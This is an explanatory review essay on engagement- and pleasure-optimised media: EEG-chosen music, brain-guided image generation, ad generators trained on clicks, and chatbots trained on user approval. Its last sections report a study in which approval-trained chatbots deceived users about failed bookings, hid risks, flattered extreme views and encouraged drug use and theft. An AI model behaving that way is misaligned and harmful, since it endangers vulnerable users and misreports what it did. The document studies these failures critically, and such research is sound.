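Most people fall somewhere in between. The usual measure of how rewarding people find music is the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* describes it as 20 statements giving a total score from 20 to 100. The statements cover five sources of reward: emotion, mood regulation, discovering new music, moving to a beat and bonding with others. In *Multiple genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, a research report on the twin study, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) conclude that the genetic influences on enjoying music are largely distinct from those on perceiving it.

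Experiments often leave out the people who respond least to music. Ueno and Shimada admitted only people who scored above 65 on the questionnaire, and analysed data from 15. In this group, fast electrical activity at the front of the head rose with both surprise and pleasure, much as it does when people win money. The result is encouraging for attempts to measure musical pleasure from brain activity, but it comes from a few people chosen because music moves them.

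### The Chill Brain-Music Interface

In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) tried to choose songs using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. They took the recordings through earphones with an electrode in each ear. The system is a closed loop, so the listener's response to one song helps to select the next.

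Each of 24 participants brought three songs that had given them chills. They heard 90 seconds of each, along with three songs brought by another participant. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100. Their own songs produced an average of 20.7 chills and a rating of 86, compared with 6.7 chills and a rating of 57 for the other participant's songs.

From this session the team built two models for every listener. The acoustic model predicts a pleasure rating from the sound of a song, which a neural network has already reduced to 128 features. Six songs are very few to learn from, so the team used LASSO, a method that chooses the weights $\beta$ by minimising

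$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of song $i$, $x_i$ holds its features and $N$ is 6. The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so most features end up with a weight of zero.

The EEG model takes four seconds of brain activity and estimates the probability that the listener is hearing one of their own favourite songs. It classified 73.6% of test windows correctly, where guessing would get about half. Kondoh and colleagues treat the estimated probability as a measure of pleasure, but people know their own favourites, so the model may be detecting recognition as well as enjoyment. The accuracy may also be inflated, because the windows overlapped by half and the team split them at random into training and test sets. Many test windows would therefore have shared part of their signal with training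 windows.

The acoustic model then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts, giving higher scores to songs that sounded like the listener's own. The team used the ranking to make four playlists of seven songs each, two to raise pleasure and two to reduce it. They used EEG for one playlist of each kind. Every playlist opened with a song from the middle of the ranking as a baseline.

For the EEG playlists, the system converted each song's average EEG score into an estimated rating on the listener's own scale. If a listener's earlier ratings had ranged from 40 to 90, a score of 0.6 became 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. It then added this estimate to the acoustic model's data, refitted the model, ranked the catalogue again and picked the next song from the top or bottom 72. For the other two playlists, it kept the original ranking and picked songs from the top or bottom 432.

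The table gives the averages for the 20 listeners whose data the team analysed. Chills exclude the opening song.

| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure (0–100) | Preference (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| Raise pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| Reduce pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51.1 | 43.4 |
| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49.2 | 42.8 |

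The playlists ranked in the order their designers hoped for. The EEG playlist designed to raise pleasure scored clearly higher on the pleasure rating than both playlists designed to reduce it. On chills, it significantly outscored only the other EEG playlist.

However, EEG updating did not significantly beat the same method without it, on chills or on any of the 14 things listeners rated. Pleasure was 9.4 points higher with EEG updating, but the plausible range ran from about 4 points lower to 22 points higher. The largest gap, about 15 points in preference, was also not significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit, so it doesn't settle whether brain data help here.

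Kondoh and colleagues argue for the EEG version partly because it beat the pleasure-reducing playlists on many measures, while the version without EEG beat them on few. But one playlist can pass a threshold that another narrowly misses even when the two don't reliably differ. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, since the EEG playlist drew from the top 1% of its ranking and the other from the top 6%.

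One direct comparison did favour updating, with an EEG score 0.038 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the system was choosing songs to raise that score, this mostly shows that it could raise it. The score also didn't match what listeners reported. Without updating, it was slightly lower for the playlist meant to raise pleasure than for the one meant to reduce it, although listeners rated the pleasure-raising playlist 9 points higher. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but an optimiser that relied on the score instead of listeners' ratings could choose music they enjoy less.

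The press account makes much stronger claims. In Neuroscience News' *Hacking Musical Chills*, text from Keio University says the results "conclusively demonstrated" that the EEG playlist was more effective than the others, and says it outperformed methods that use acoustics alone. The article adds that the system "identifies the exact moment the brain's reward system spikes". But Kondoh and colleagues write in the paper that they did not design the model to detect the precise timing of chills, and that with only two electrodes they could not trace the signal to a particular part of the brain.

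All of the paper's authors work for VIE, which makes the earphones. They took no physical measurements of chills, such as skin conductance, though these might not have been good evidence of pleasure. In drug studies they cite, changing dopamine altered the pleasure people reported but not their skin conductance, while an opioid drug altered skin conductance but not reported pleasure.

The experiment did not include an ordinary playlist, such as one from a streaming service, so it cannot show whether either pleasure-raising playlist improves on what people already have. The closest benchmark is the first session, where listeners rated their own songs 86, compared with 69.5 for the best playlist. The comparison is loose, because people were rating single songs they had chosen for giving them chills, but so far listeners seem better at choosing music for their own pleasure than the method used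 to make the playlists.

### Generators that read the listener

*MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop system that composes new music instead of choosing from existing recordings. It uses EEG to estimate the listener's mood on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). A language model looks up advice in a collection of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and writes a plan for features such as tempo, texture and loudness. A music generator then turns the plan and the mood estimates into ten seconds of audio.

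After the person has listened, the system estimates their mood again. If $e'$ is the new estimate and $e^*$ the mood the system is aiming for, the next target is

$$e' + \alpha\,(e^* - e')$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a listener at 0.4 on valence whose target is 0.8 gets music aimed at 0.6. The system is designed to bring people to a chosen mood and hold them there, not to maximise pleasure, and it doesn't take listening time into account.

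In a pilot test, volunteers heard music generated by the full system and by two simpler versions, as well as a playlist chosen by people, without knowing which was which. They rated the human playlist as more natural (4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.12), but rated the generated music slightly higher for matching the intended emotion (4.21 compared with 4.06) and for helpfulness (4.18 compared with 4.01). Valence, or how positive an emotion is, also improved a little more with the generated music (0.22 compared with 0.18).

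Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so such small gaps are hard to interpret. They also estimated the improvement in mood from EEG. Their decoder distinguished high from low valence with 76.8% accuracy on a standard set of recordings, so the apparent improvement could easily reflect something else. They describe the result as a non-clinical pilot and don't claim that the system works as therapy.

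Other closed-loop systems are at an earlier stage. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, for a 2027 conference) describes a website that uses a consumer EEG headband to recommend existing songs. The researchers showed that it responds quickly enough to keep up with the signal, and that adding the live signal didn't significantly change its accuracy on old listening data. They did not test whether anyone enjoyed the songs more, and they call their mood readings proxies rather than validated measurements.

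*From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) treats the move from brain-guided selection of sounds to brain-guided generation as a future step, but it describes an experiment that may be the closest yet to producing an auditory superstimulus. Xing and colleagues used brain scans and a neural network to synthesise sounds for brain areas that respond preferentially to speech or to music. The sounds were acoustically unlike real speech or music, yet those areas responded as if they were speech or music. This shows that a generator can find effective sounds that nobody would have thought to record. Li and He do not report that the sounds were more pleasant than real music or produced a stronger response, which a superstimulus would have to do.

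### What streaming services can see

Ordinary streaming services use much cruder signals. Roccotelli and colleagues say that commercial recommenders rely on records of separate actions, such as clicks, plays and ratings, and Kondoh and colleagues say that services like Spotify typically base recommendations on a person's listening history. The music recommender that Matveev and colleagues tested on recorded data looks several tracks ahead, but it still has no direct measure of whether listeners are enjoying the music.

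Maximising listening and maximising pleasure could lead to different music. Suppose that one playlist of ten songs gives a listener two overwhelming moments and three songs they skip, while another gives them ten pleasant songs they barely notice. A service that counts completed songs would score the playlists 7 and 10, and favour the second. People often play music while working, cooking or falling asleep, when a song that demands attention is a nuisance. The main risk of optimising music for engagement may therefore be unobjectionable songs rather than irresistible ones. This is a guess based on incentives, and I would need listening data to be confident in it.

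Engagement with AI-generated tracks is even harder to interpret. The volunteers who tried MindMelody rated clips the researchers had asked them to hear, so they never chose whether to play a clip, skip it or return to it the next day. Play counts on a streaming service wouldn't resolve this, because the service decides how prominently to place each track. A fair comparison would randomly assign generated and human-made tracks to the same positions, then examine skips, replays and what listeners said about them.

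There is no public evidence that any company trains a commercial music generator on plays, skips or replays. Companies publish little about their training, so this is weak evidence that none does. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on pairs of ads with different click rates, and a music company could use the same method with pairs of tracks that similar listeners had skipped or finished. The resulting generator might disappoint, though, because listeners often skip within seconds, and the reward model could learn a lot about openings but very little about what makes a piece worth hearing to the end.

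### Familiarity, boredom and taste

People still get chills from songs they have heard dozens of times, although under the prediction-error rule a reward that never changes soon stops producing errors. The 2011 experiment admitted only people whose chills did not fade with repetition. Gold and colleagues found that a melody's complexity still affected how much people liked it after several hearings. Familiar music evidently still gives some pleasure, so prediction error can't be the whole explanation.

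A music generator has difficulty using familiarity to increase pleasure, because everything it makes is new. A favourite song may owe much of its effect to memories of when someone first heard it, and adjusting a new song's tempo or harmony can't supply those memories.

Boredom may also limit how much pleasure a playlist can give. In Kondoh and colleagues' experiment, the EEG score fell over the course of every playlist. They suggest that tiredness or changes in the ear could be the cause, since the playlists lasted 40 minutes in total. Listeners may also have been getting used to the music. If so, a system that aimed for a chill in every song would weaken the effect, and might do better to space the chills out.

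Taste is the hardest of the three to model. A system whose only data on a listener is six songs will tend to offer similar ones, and it will miss music the listener would have come to love next year.

### When pleasure becomes exploitation

A change of key can move listeners without their weighing up reasons to be moved. The music bypasses their judgement, but this is not ordinarily manipulation, because they chose to be affected, know roughly what is going on and can stop. If every influence that bypasses judgement were manipulation, every good composer would count as a manipulator.

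A system that got better at choosing or generating pleasurable music would seem to be providing a better service. In the two-part model of the user, a song that gives more pleasure makes the session more valuable to the reflective part, provided it doesn't also make the session harder to leave. Kondoh and colleagues mention an experiment that it would be strange to call exploitative, in which researchers modified the sound of music to strengthen neural markers of pleasure. Afterwards, people who had not enjoyed music at first enjoyed it more and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety.

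In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, a position paper about chatbots, Morgan and Ackerman say they think there is cause for concern well short of addiction, whenever a system hinders a user's interests, including their freedom over how they spend their time. By this standard, pleasure from music is harmful when it keeps listeners from something else they want. Forty minutes of chills on a train may do no harm, but at two in the morning, a listener loses sleep they wanted if the system has learned which song will stop them from taking off their headphones.

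The listener should judge whether the music was worth the lost sleep, because they are enjoying every minute of it and nobody else is entitled to say the sleep mattered more. They have had a good night if they would choose it again the next day. But if they repeatedly plan to stop at midnight and fail, the system is using their pleasure, real as it is, to keep them listening against their own intentions.

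In the drug study, pleasure and motivation rose and fell together. People who return to music therefore probably do enjoy it, which is mildly reassuring. But a designer who aimed only at pleasure might also strengthen the urge to keep listening, without measuring that urge.

A third party can exploit musical pleasure even when the listener loses no time. A shop, for example, might choose music that puts customers in a mood to spend. The customers may like the songs, but they didn't ask the shop to use their mood to increase sales, and most would not notice that it had. This hidden purpose would be objectionable even if the music were wonderful.

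Kondoh and colleagues' system could just as easily build a playlist that reduces pleasure, by picking from the other end of the ranking. In the Keio University text that Neuroscience News republished, Sotaro Kondoh suggests that the technology could offer emotional support on commutes or before sleep. A system that maximised listening time would serve the listener poorly before sleep, because it would score their stopping as a loss when it should be scored as a success.

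## Images and videos generated to maximise a response

Most systems that use music to please a listener choose among finished songs. In activation maximisation, researchers instead keep altering a single image until it draws the strongest response they can get. This is the most direct way to find out whether a generator can produce a superstimulus. The results differ greatly depending on whether the response comes from an artificial network, a model of a brain or an actual brain.

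### How activation maximisation works

The technique is a loop:

1. Start from an image, which may be random noise.
2. Score it by the response it produces, or by the response a model predicts.
3. Change the image to raise the score.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Changing the image in the right direction is easy if the response comes from an artificial network, because a programmer can calculate how much each pixel contributes. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, writes the goal as

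$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

where $x$ is the image's pixels and $f(x)$ is the response. Training normally holds the images fixed and adjusts the network. Activation maximisation holds the network fixed and adjusts the image.

Nobody can do this calculation for a living brain, because nobody knows its full wiring. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes a program called XDream that needs only the measured response to each picture. A generative network turns a string of numbers into a picture. XDream presents 20 pictures, records the responses, and uses a genetic algorithm to produce the next 20 strings from those whose pictures drew the strongest responses.

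Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on units in image-recognition networks, which stood in for neurons. In their main example, XDream generated 10,000 pictures over 500 rounds. The unit's response climbed quickly, levelled off at about round 300 and reached 72.42, which was 79% higher than its response to the best of 1.4 million photographs (40.55). XDream's images also drew a stronger response than any photograph for the vast majority of the other units they tried, across seven networks.

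For a unit in an artificial network that detects loudspeakers, the best photograph showed a loudspeaker, while the optimised image that beat it had loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object. The effect is not limited to artificial networks. In earlier work on macaques, XDream made images that drove neurons in the visual cortex more strongly than a large set of natural images did. But those neurons detect shapes, so the result does not show that optimised images can drive a reward system. Evans notes that images made by activation maximisation lack coherence, emotional expressiveness and variety, which people presumably want from a picture.

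XDream needs nothing except a number for each picture. In principle, that number could be the seconds a person spends looking.

### Images built for a human brain

Showing a person 10,000 pictures in a scanner, at four seconds each, would take eleven hours. Researchers therefore start with a brain-encoding model, which learns from existing scans to predict brain activity from an image, and run the optimisation loop on its predictions. The scans come from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Researchers test the results on real people only at the end, if at all. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly trained their adversary on a simulated person before testing it on real people.

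In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) built their encoding model on an ordinary image-recognition network. They ran frames from film clips that people had watched in an fMRI scanner through the network, and fitted about 78,000 of its internal measurements per frame to the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue that is the unit of an fMRI scan. To generate an image, they started from noise and adjusted it over 2,500 rounds to raise the predicted activity of a chosen voxel.

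The images generated to maximise predicted activity fit what neuroscientists already knew about these brain regions. Images for voxels in face-selective regions developed eyes and mouths, and images for scene-selective regions developed buildings and streets.

To measure real activity, Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five whole brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, images made for that region drew a stronger response than images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically reliable in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people's predicted responses also drew stronger responses from their target regions in four new people, reliably in three regions. The study compared the images only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they draw a stronger response than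 a good photograph.

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) tried to tailor images to individual people. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs, and trained separate prediction models for each person. Their system, *NeuroVolve*, starts from a real picture and alters a compact description of it instead of its pixels. An image generator then turns the description back into a picture, which keeps the result recognisable.

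NeuroVolve generated different images for different people from the same 1,000 starting pictures. When it targeted a face-selective brain region, the best images for two people showed young children, those for another showed adult faces with bright graphics, and those for a fourth showed groups of adults interacting. People for whom similar natural photographs had the highest predicted responses also tended to get similar generated images for this region, with a correlation of 0.80. The link was weak in three of the six regions.

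A second set of prediction models, which had not guided the search, scored the generated images above the best natural photographs for most people and regions. These images are therefore predicted to be personal superstimuli, but nobody scanned the eight people while they looked at them. Chen and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which images tailored to one person drew stronger responses in some of that person's visual regions than images tailored to other people.

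They ran a new scan for a different target, the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is important in emotion. They averaged the eight people's models, so the images were not tailored to any one person. They took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and used NeuroVolve to make one version of each with a higher predicted response and one with a lower. The "up" images filled with smiling or open-mouthed faces, often with visible teeth, and the "down" images with buildings and vehicles. Six new people then saw these images in a scanner, along with the original 65 photographs and the natural photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

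The "up" images produced a clearly higher measured response than the photographs they came from, but no higher than the best natural photographs. The "down" images lowered the response slightly, but not by a statistically reliable amount. NeuroVolve could therefore turn a neutral picture into one about as effective as the best in a collection of 72,000, but in the scanner it did not produce a superstimulus. A stronger amygdala response is hard to interpret because both fear and delight can cause it.

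### Predicting responses to video

Meta's TRIBE v2 extends this kind of prediction to video with sound and speech (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). It uses existing AI models to convert the pictures, sound and words into numbers, which a transformer combines to predict fMRI activity across the brain, second by second.

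The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* states that Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, but the paper on the model lists only 452 hours from 25 people as training data and uses the other 695 people for testing. If anything, that makes the results more impressive, because most of the people the model was tested on were not in its training data. In the cleanest set of recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical individual's scan, which contains a lot of noise.

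D'Ascoli and colleagues could adapt TRIBE v2 to predict one viewer's responses rather than an average, but this took up to an hour of that person's scans. Their predictions were also two to three times weaker for regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, than for the cortex. The reward system lies largely in those deeper regions.

Meta released the code and trained model for TRIBE v2, so anyone can use it to score a video or optimise an image. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran activation maximisation on the model with a single consumer graphics card. Their best image for a face-selective region had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Nobody viewed the image in a brain scanner to test the prediction. Bladon and Bent suspect that the optimiser found patterns that happen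 to suit the model especially well. In a colour version, it added fine pink and teal texture that raised the score. The fourfold gain in predicted response may therefore be smaller or absent in a person.

Some people already use models of this kind as ready-made predictors of engagement. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, call this a growing practice and test whether it works. They say they used the TRIBE model that won a brain-prediction contest in 2025, but the released file they name is TRIBE v2, so they appear to have tested the newer version.

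They ran the model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and reduced its output to one number per second:

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}$$

Here $P_{t,v}$ is the predicted activity at point $v$ in second $t$, and $V$ is the number of points, about 20,000. The researchers compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the parts of a video that viewers go back to. People often replay openings regardless of content, so the researchers first removed the general trend over time from both curves.

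The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.15. The correlation for the soundtrack's loudness was similar, at 0.04. Predicted activity was also unrelated to a video's views or likes, though all 48 videos were already popular, which makes differences hard to detect.

Sahu and Pandey also tried a more flexible method, training a second model to predict replays from the predicted brain activity. It did no better than guessing the average replay curve of the other videos, as both gave a correlation of 0.47. With a stricter correction for timing, the model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions fitted other videos as well as the right one. Someone selling a tool of this kind could report the 0.47 without realising that it is misleading.

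The test doesn't rule out a small relationship. Replays are also a poor measure of enjoyment, because people rewind when they miss a word or want to copy a recipe. Still, the replay data were consistent enough that a good predictor could have reached about 0.9.

### Looking for reward in the right place

Sahu and Pandey's summary measure of brain activity could hide a reward response. If a region covering 1% of the cortex doubles its activity from 1 to 2 while everything else stays at 1, the measure rises from 1 to $\sqrt{0.99 + 0.01 \times 4} \approx 1.015$, an increase of 1.5%. A loud noise or a sudden cut could easily cause a larger change. Because the measure squares activity, it also treats a fall below zero the same as a rise above it.

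The researchers therefore repeated the test on separate regions, including one at the front of the cortex that helps represent value. The correlation there was 0.088, still not distinguishable from zero. They could not test the nucleus accumbens, because it lies beneath the cortex and the released model predicts activity only on the cortical surface. But activity in the accumbens, which is closely tied to wanting, has the best record of any region for forecasting what large numbers of people will choose.

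The best-known example is *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011). In 2006, Berns and Moore downloaded 120 songs by little-known artists from MySpace. Twenty-seven adolescents each lay in a scanner, listened to 15-second clips of 60 of the songs, and rated how much they liked each one. More than three years later, the researchers looked up sales and found figures for 87 of the 120 songs.

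Activity in the nucleus accumbens had a correlation of 0.32 with the songs' later sales (on a logarithmic scale, because a few songs sold far more than the rest). The listeners' own ratings had a correlation of 0.11, which could be due to chance. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking, since activity in the region associated with wanting predicted sales and stated liking did not. Berns and Moore suggest other explanations, including that their rating questions were too crude.

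A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in sales. When the researchers used activity in two reward-related brain regions and counted 15,000 sales as a hit, they correctly identified 80% of the songs that failed but only 30% of those that succeeded.

Later studies found a similar pattern with other products. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they decided whether to back projects on a crowdfunding site. Activity in the accumbens and in part of the frontal cortex predicted each person's own choices, but only accumbens activity forecast which projects got funded weeks later. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* extends the finding to online videos. Accumbens activity in 40 people forecast the choices of 992 internet users, while the 40 people's own choices did not.

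These studies measured brain activity with a scanner, so they give no reason to trust a prediction model that leaves out the accumbens. Sahu and Pandey see an encoding model that includes it as the natural next step, and such a model might do better. They also suspect a deeper problem: averaging over many people and videos makes these models accurate, but it may also remove the moment-to-moment differences that drive behaviour.

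### Clicks and watch time as the score

A platform can use the same loop as XDream, but score content by people's behaviour instead of neurons' responses. In one forecast, a service that generates short videos connects its generator to an optimiser that adjusts the generator's settings. Some settings have names, such as colour saturation, cuteness or how quickly the content changes, and others are numbers with no obvious meaning. If an A/B test shows that an adjustment raises engagement, the service keeps it and starts the next test. The service runs separate optimisers for teenage girls in one country, for every subculture and eventually for every user.

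Every part of this exists, but the effect of a change is harder to detect in smaller groups. Suppose that a change raises the click rate from 1.46% to 1.54%. A test needs about 360,000 views of each version to detect it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real effect. Watch time provides more information per view. If its standard deviation roughly equals its average, detecting a 5% improvement takes roughly 6,300 views of each version. Testing one such change on a single person who watches 300 videos a day would take six weeks, and their tastes may have changed by then.

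Companies avoid this problem by training a reward model on everyone's behaviour, so that it can estimate what will work on a person or group from what worked on similar ones. The click rates above come from a system of this kind at the Chinese retailer JD.com, described in *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system generates backgrounds for product pictures in advertisements.

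For each product, the system sorts shoppers into at most five groups, using data such as their age, purchasing power and sensitivity to promotions. The team's figure of 610,000 groups is a total over a very large number of products, so it does not mean that shoppers are targeted almost individually. A reward model learns which of two pictures each group clicks more, and the team then trains the generator to favour that picture. In a one-week test on 10,000 heavily viewed products, the click rates were as follows.

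| Image generator | Click rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 1.46% | – |
| Trained on clicks, same preferences for everyone | 1.51% | +3.4% |
| Lu and colleagues' method without group data | 1.48% | +1.4% |
| Lu and colleagues' method with group data | 1.54% | +5.5% |

The method that produces the same image for everyone comes from an earlier paper, *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Most of the gain came from training on clicks, and tailoring added about 2% over the best method without it. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error. The tailored images for one cosmetic product differed in having vivid colours, a minimalist palette or a photographic style, and were far from irresistible.

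Kuaishou, the short-video app, has moved closer to making videos for individuals. In *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each video has two sets of codes, one for what it shows and one for its style, rhythm and atmosphere. A recommender predicts the codes of the video a user would want next. A language model then turns those codes into a shot-by-shot script, and other software agents plan the visuals, sound and effects. Ordinarily, the recommender would use the codes to find a similar existing video.

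The system is rewarded in training mainly for users' clicks and conversions, with video quality and fit to the user's interests as constraints. In live tests of advertisements on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, it raised revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. To save money, it stores finished videos by code and reuses them, so people with the same predicted interests can get the same video.

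In their TikTok advertising system, Bu and colleagues used clicks to train the model that plans each advertisement, but not the model that generates the video. The planner chooses from more than a dozen strategies that human experts wrote, such as using stronger music or sharpening the call to buy. It can also retrieve the best-performing videos on the platform and imitate how they tell a story. This limits the search to things advertisers already do. A video generator trained directly on clicks would have far more room to find something strange.

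Bu and colleagues say they collected data in batches and trained the planner between them, rather than letting the system learn continuously, because each video needs many views before its click rate is reliable. The forecast of constant testing therefore seems right that content will be tailored to ever smaller groups, but probably wrong about how. Predictions from pooled data can be used to tailor content to small groups well before anyone could run a separate test on each.

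All three systems make advertisements, and none is trained on watch time. An advertisement needs only one click, which the viewer may forget at once, whereas an entertainment feed trained on watch time would be rewarded for keeping people watching. Results from advertising therefore can't settle whether a generator could exploit a reward response, and evidence from such a feed would bear on the question more directly.

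### Feeds of generated video

Companies have run entertainment feeds made entirely of AI-generated video. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI followed within days with the Sora app. Users type a description, the model makes a short clip, and a recommendation algorithm determines who sees it. OpenAI said at the launch that it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the app. The closure is weak evidence that people tire of generated video, because the expense of generating video could also explain it.

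A feed like this can become more engaging even if nobody trains the generator on engagement. Both apps let people remix one another's clips. If users copy whatever does well, and the recommender spreads the copies that hold attention longest, the feed works like a slow version of XDream, with users supplying the variations.

### Brain prediction or plain behaviour

Content that exploits a reward response is more likely to come from optimising on behaviour than on brain activity. The studies in which brain activity was the better predictor compared it with the choices or ratings of the same few dozen people. A platform does not need to forecast from so small a sample, because it can show a video to thousands of people and measure what they do. That behaviour is also what it earns money from.

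A company can also correct errors more easily in a model that predicts clicks than in one that predicts brain activity. An optimiser will exploit the errors of any model it trains against. If a video with a high predicted click rate gets few clicks, the platform finds out within days from ordinary use and can retrain the model. To find the same kind of error in a brain-encoding model, the company would have to put people in a scanner.

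Predicting brain responses could still be useful before a video has any viewers, particularly if a future model covered the accumbens well. Cheap sensors might also make it practical to measure responses directly, although playlists chosen with EEG earphones did not reliably beat those chosen without them. For now, a company that wanted to hold people's attention would probably learn more from its own logs. YouTube creators seem to have discovered the appeal of the open-mouthed face by noticing which thumbnails people clicked, while NeuroVolve arrived at much the same image using brain scans from eight people.

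Like session length, watch time does not distinguish videos people love from ones they cannot stop watching. Researchers could test which kind a generator has learned to make by randomly assigning users to a feed from a generator trained on watch time or from the same generator without that training. They could then ask both groups the next day whether they were glad they had watched.

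## Chatbots trained on users' approval

People react to a chatbot's reply within seconds by writing back, asking for a different answer, rating it thumbs up or down, or leaving. A company can train the chatbot on any of these reactions. A chatbot can also respond to what people tell it about themselves, which gives it more information about them than a video feed has. Training on approval may encourage sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of what is true or good for them.

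### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make them more engaging. The researchers started with GPT-J, a small language model, and trained it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

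They then added a filter. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that a reward model scored highest. The team trained the reward model on logs of past conversations, using signs that a reply had worked, such as the user continuing to talk. If a conversation had ten replies, for instance, the team might label the first eight as engaging and the last two as not. Under this rule, a reply that ends the conversation by solving the user's problem or persuading them to go to bed counts as a failure.

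Another sign was that the user did not press the button for a different reply. The team tested both signs, separately and together, on new users over 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a filter.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
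| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations were up to 70% longer. The paper's abstract links that figure to the 30% rise in retention, but the filter that produced that rise lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

The filter that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that people rejected helped retention more than prolonging the conversation did, which gives some support to companies that prefer retention to session length as a measure of value. But the team did not ask whether users were better off, and assumed that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves.

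These effects are far larger than the fractions of a per cent that Kuaishou gained from reinforcement learning, probably because Chai started with a chatbot that nobody had yet optimised for engagement. They are also relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase raises that to 13.

Chai's experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its filter could only choose from replies that a weak model had already drafted. Training can make a model write things it would otherwise almost never write.

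### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot trains directly on approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
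2. That model rates the chatbot's replies from the user's point of view, on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. The team treats the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

The rating in the second step is an average over the scores the model might give:

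$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability that the simulated user gives a score of $k$. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each reply, so it is well suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many other methods need people to compare two replies to the same message.

The team built four settings in which they expected approval to reward bad behaviour.

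| Setting | Situation | What users approve of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or violence | Validation | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Good news | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
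| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Replies that follow a harmful choice, which always turns out to be pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question hints at their opinions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations and in politics, where it was already quite sycophantic. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of conversations that a language model rated as harmful rose to 100% for users who rewarded harmful behaviour.

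In one advice conversation, an organ transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained model replied that one missed dose would probably not make a huge difference. In a therapy conversation, the model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell stolen medicine to pay for lottery tickets, and explained how to avoid notice.

As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers built in the weakness. They wrote the users' preferences so that these replies would earn approval. But here, learning to exploit the weakness also meant overriding the model's earlier safety training.

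### Finding the users who reward bad advice

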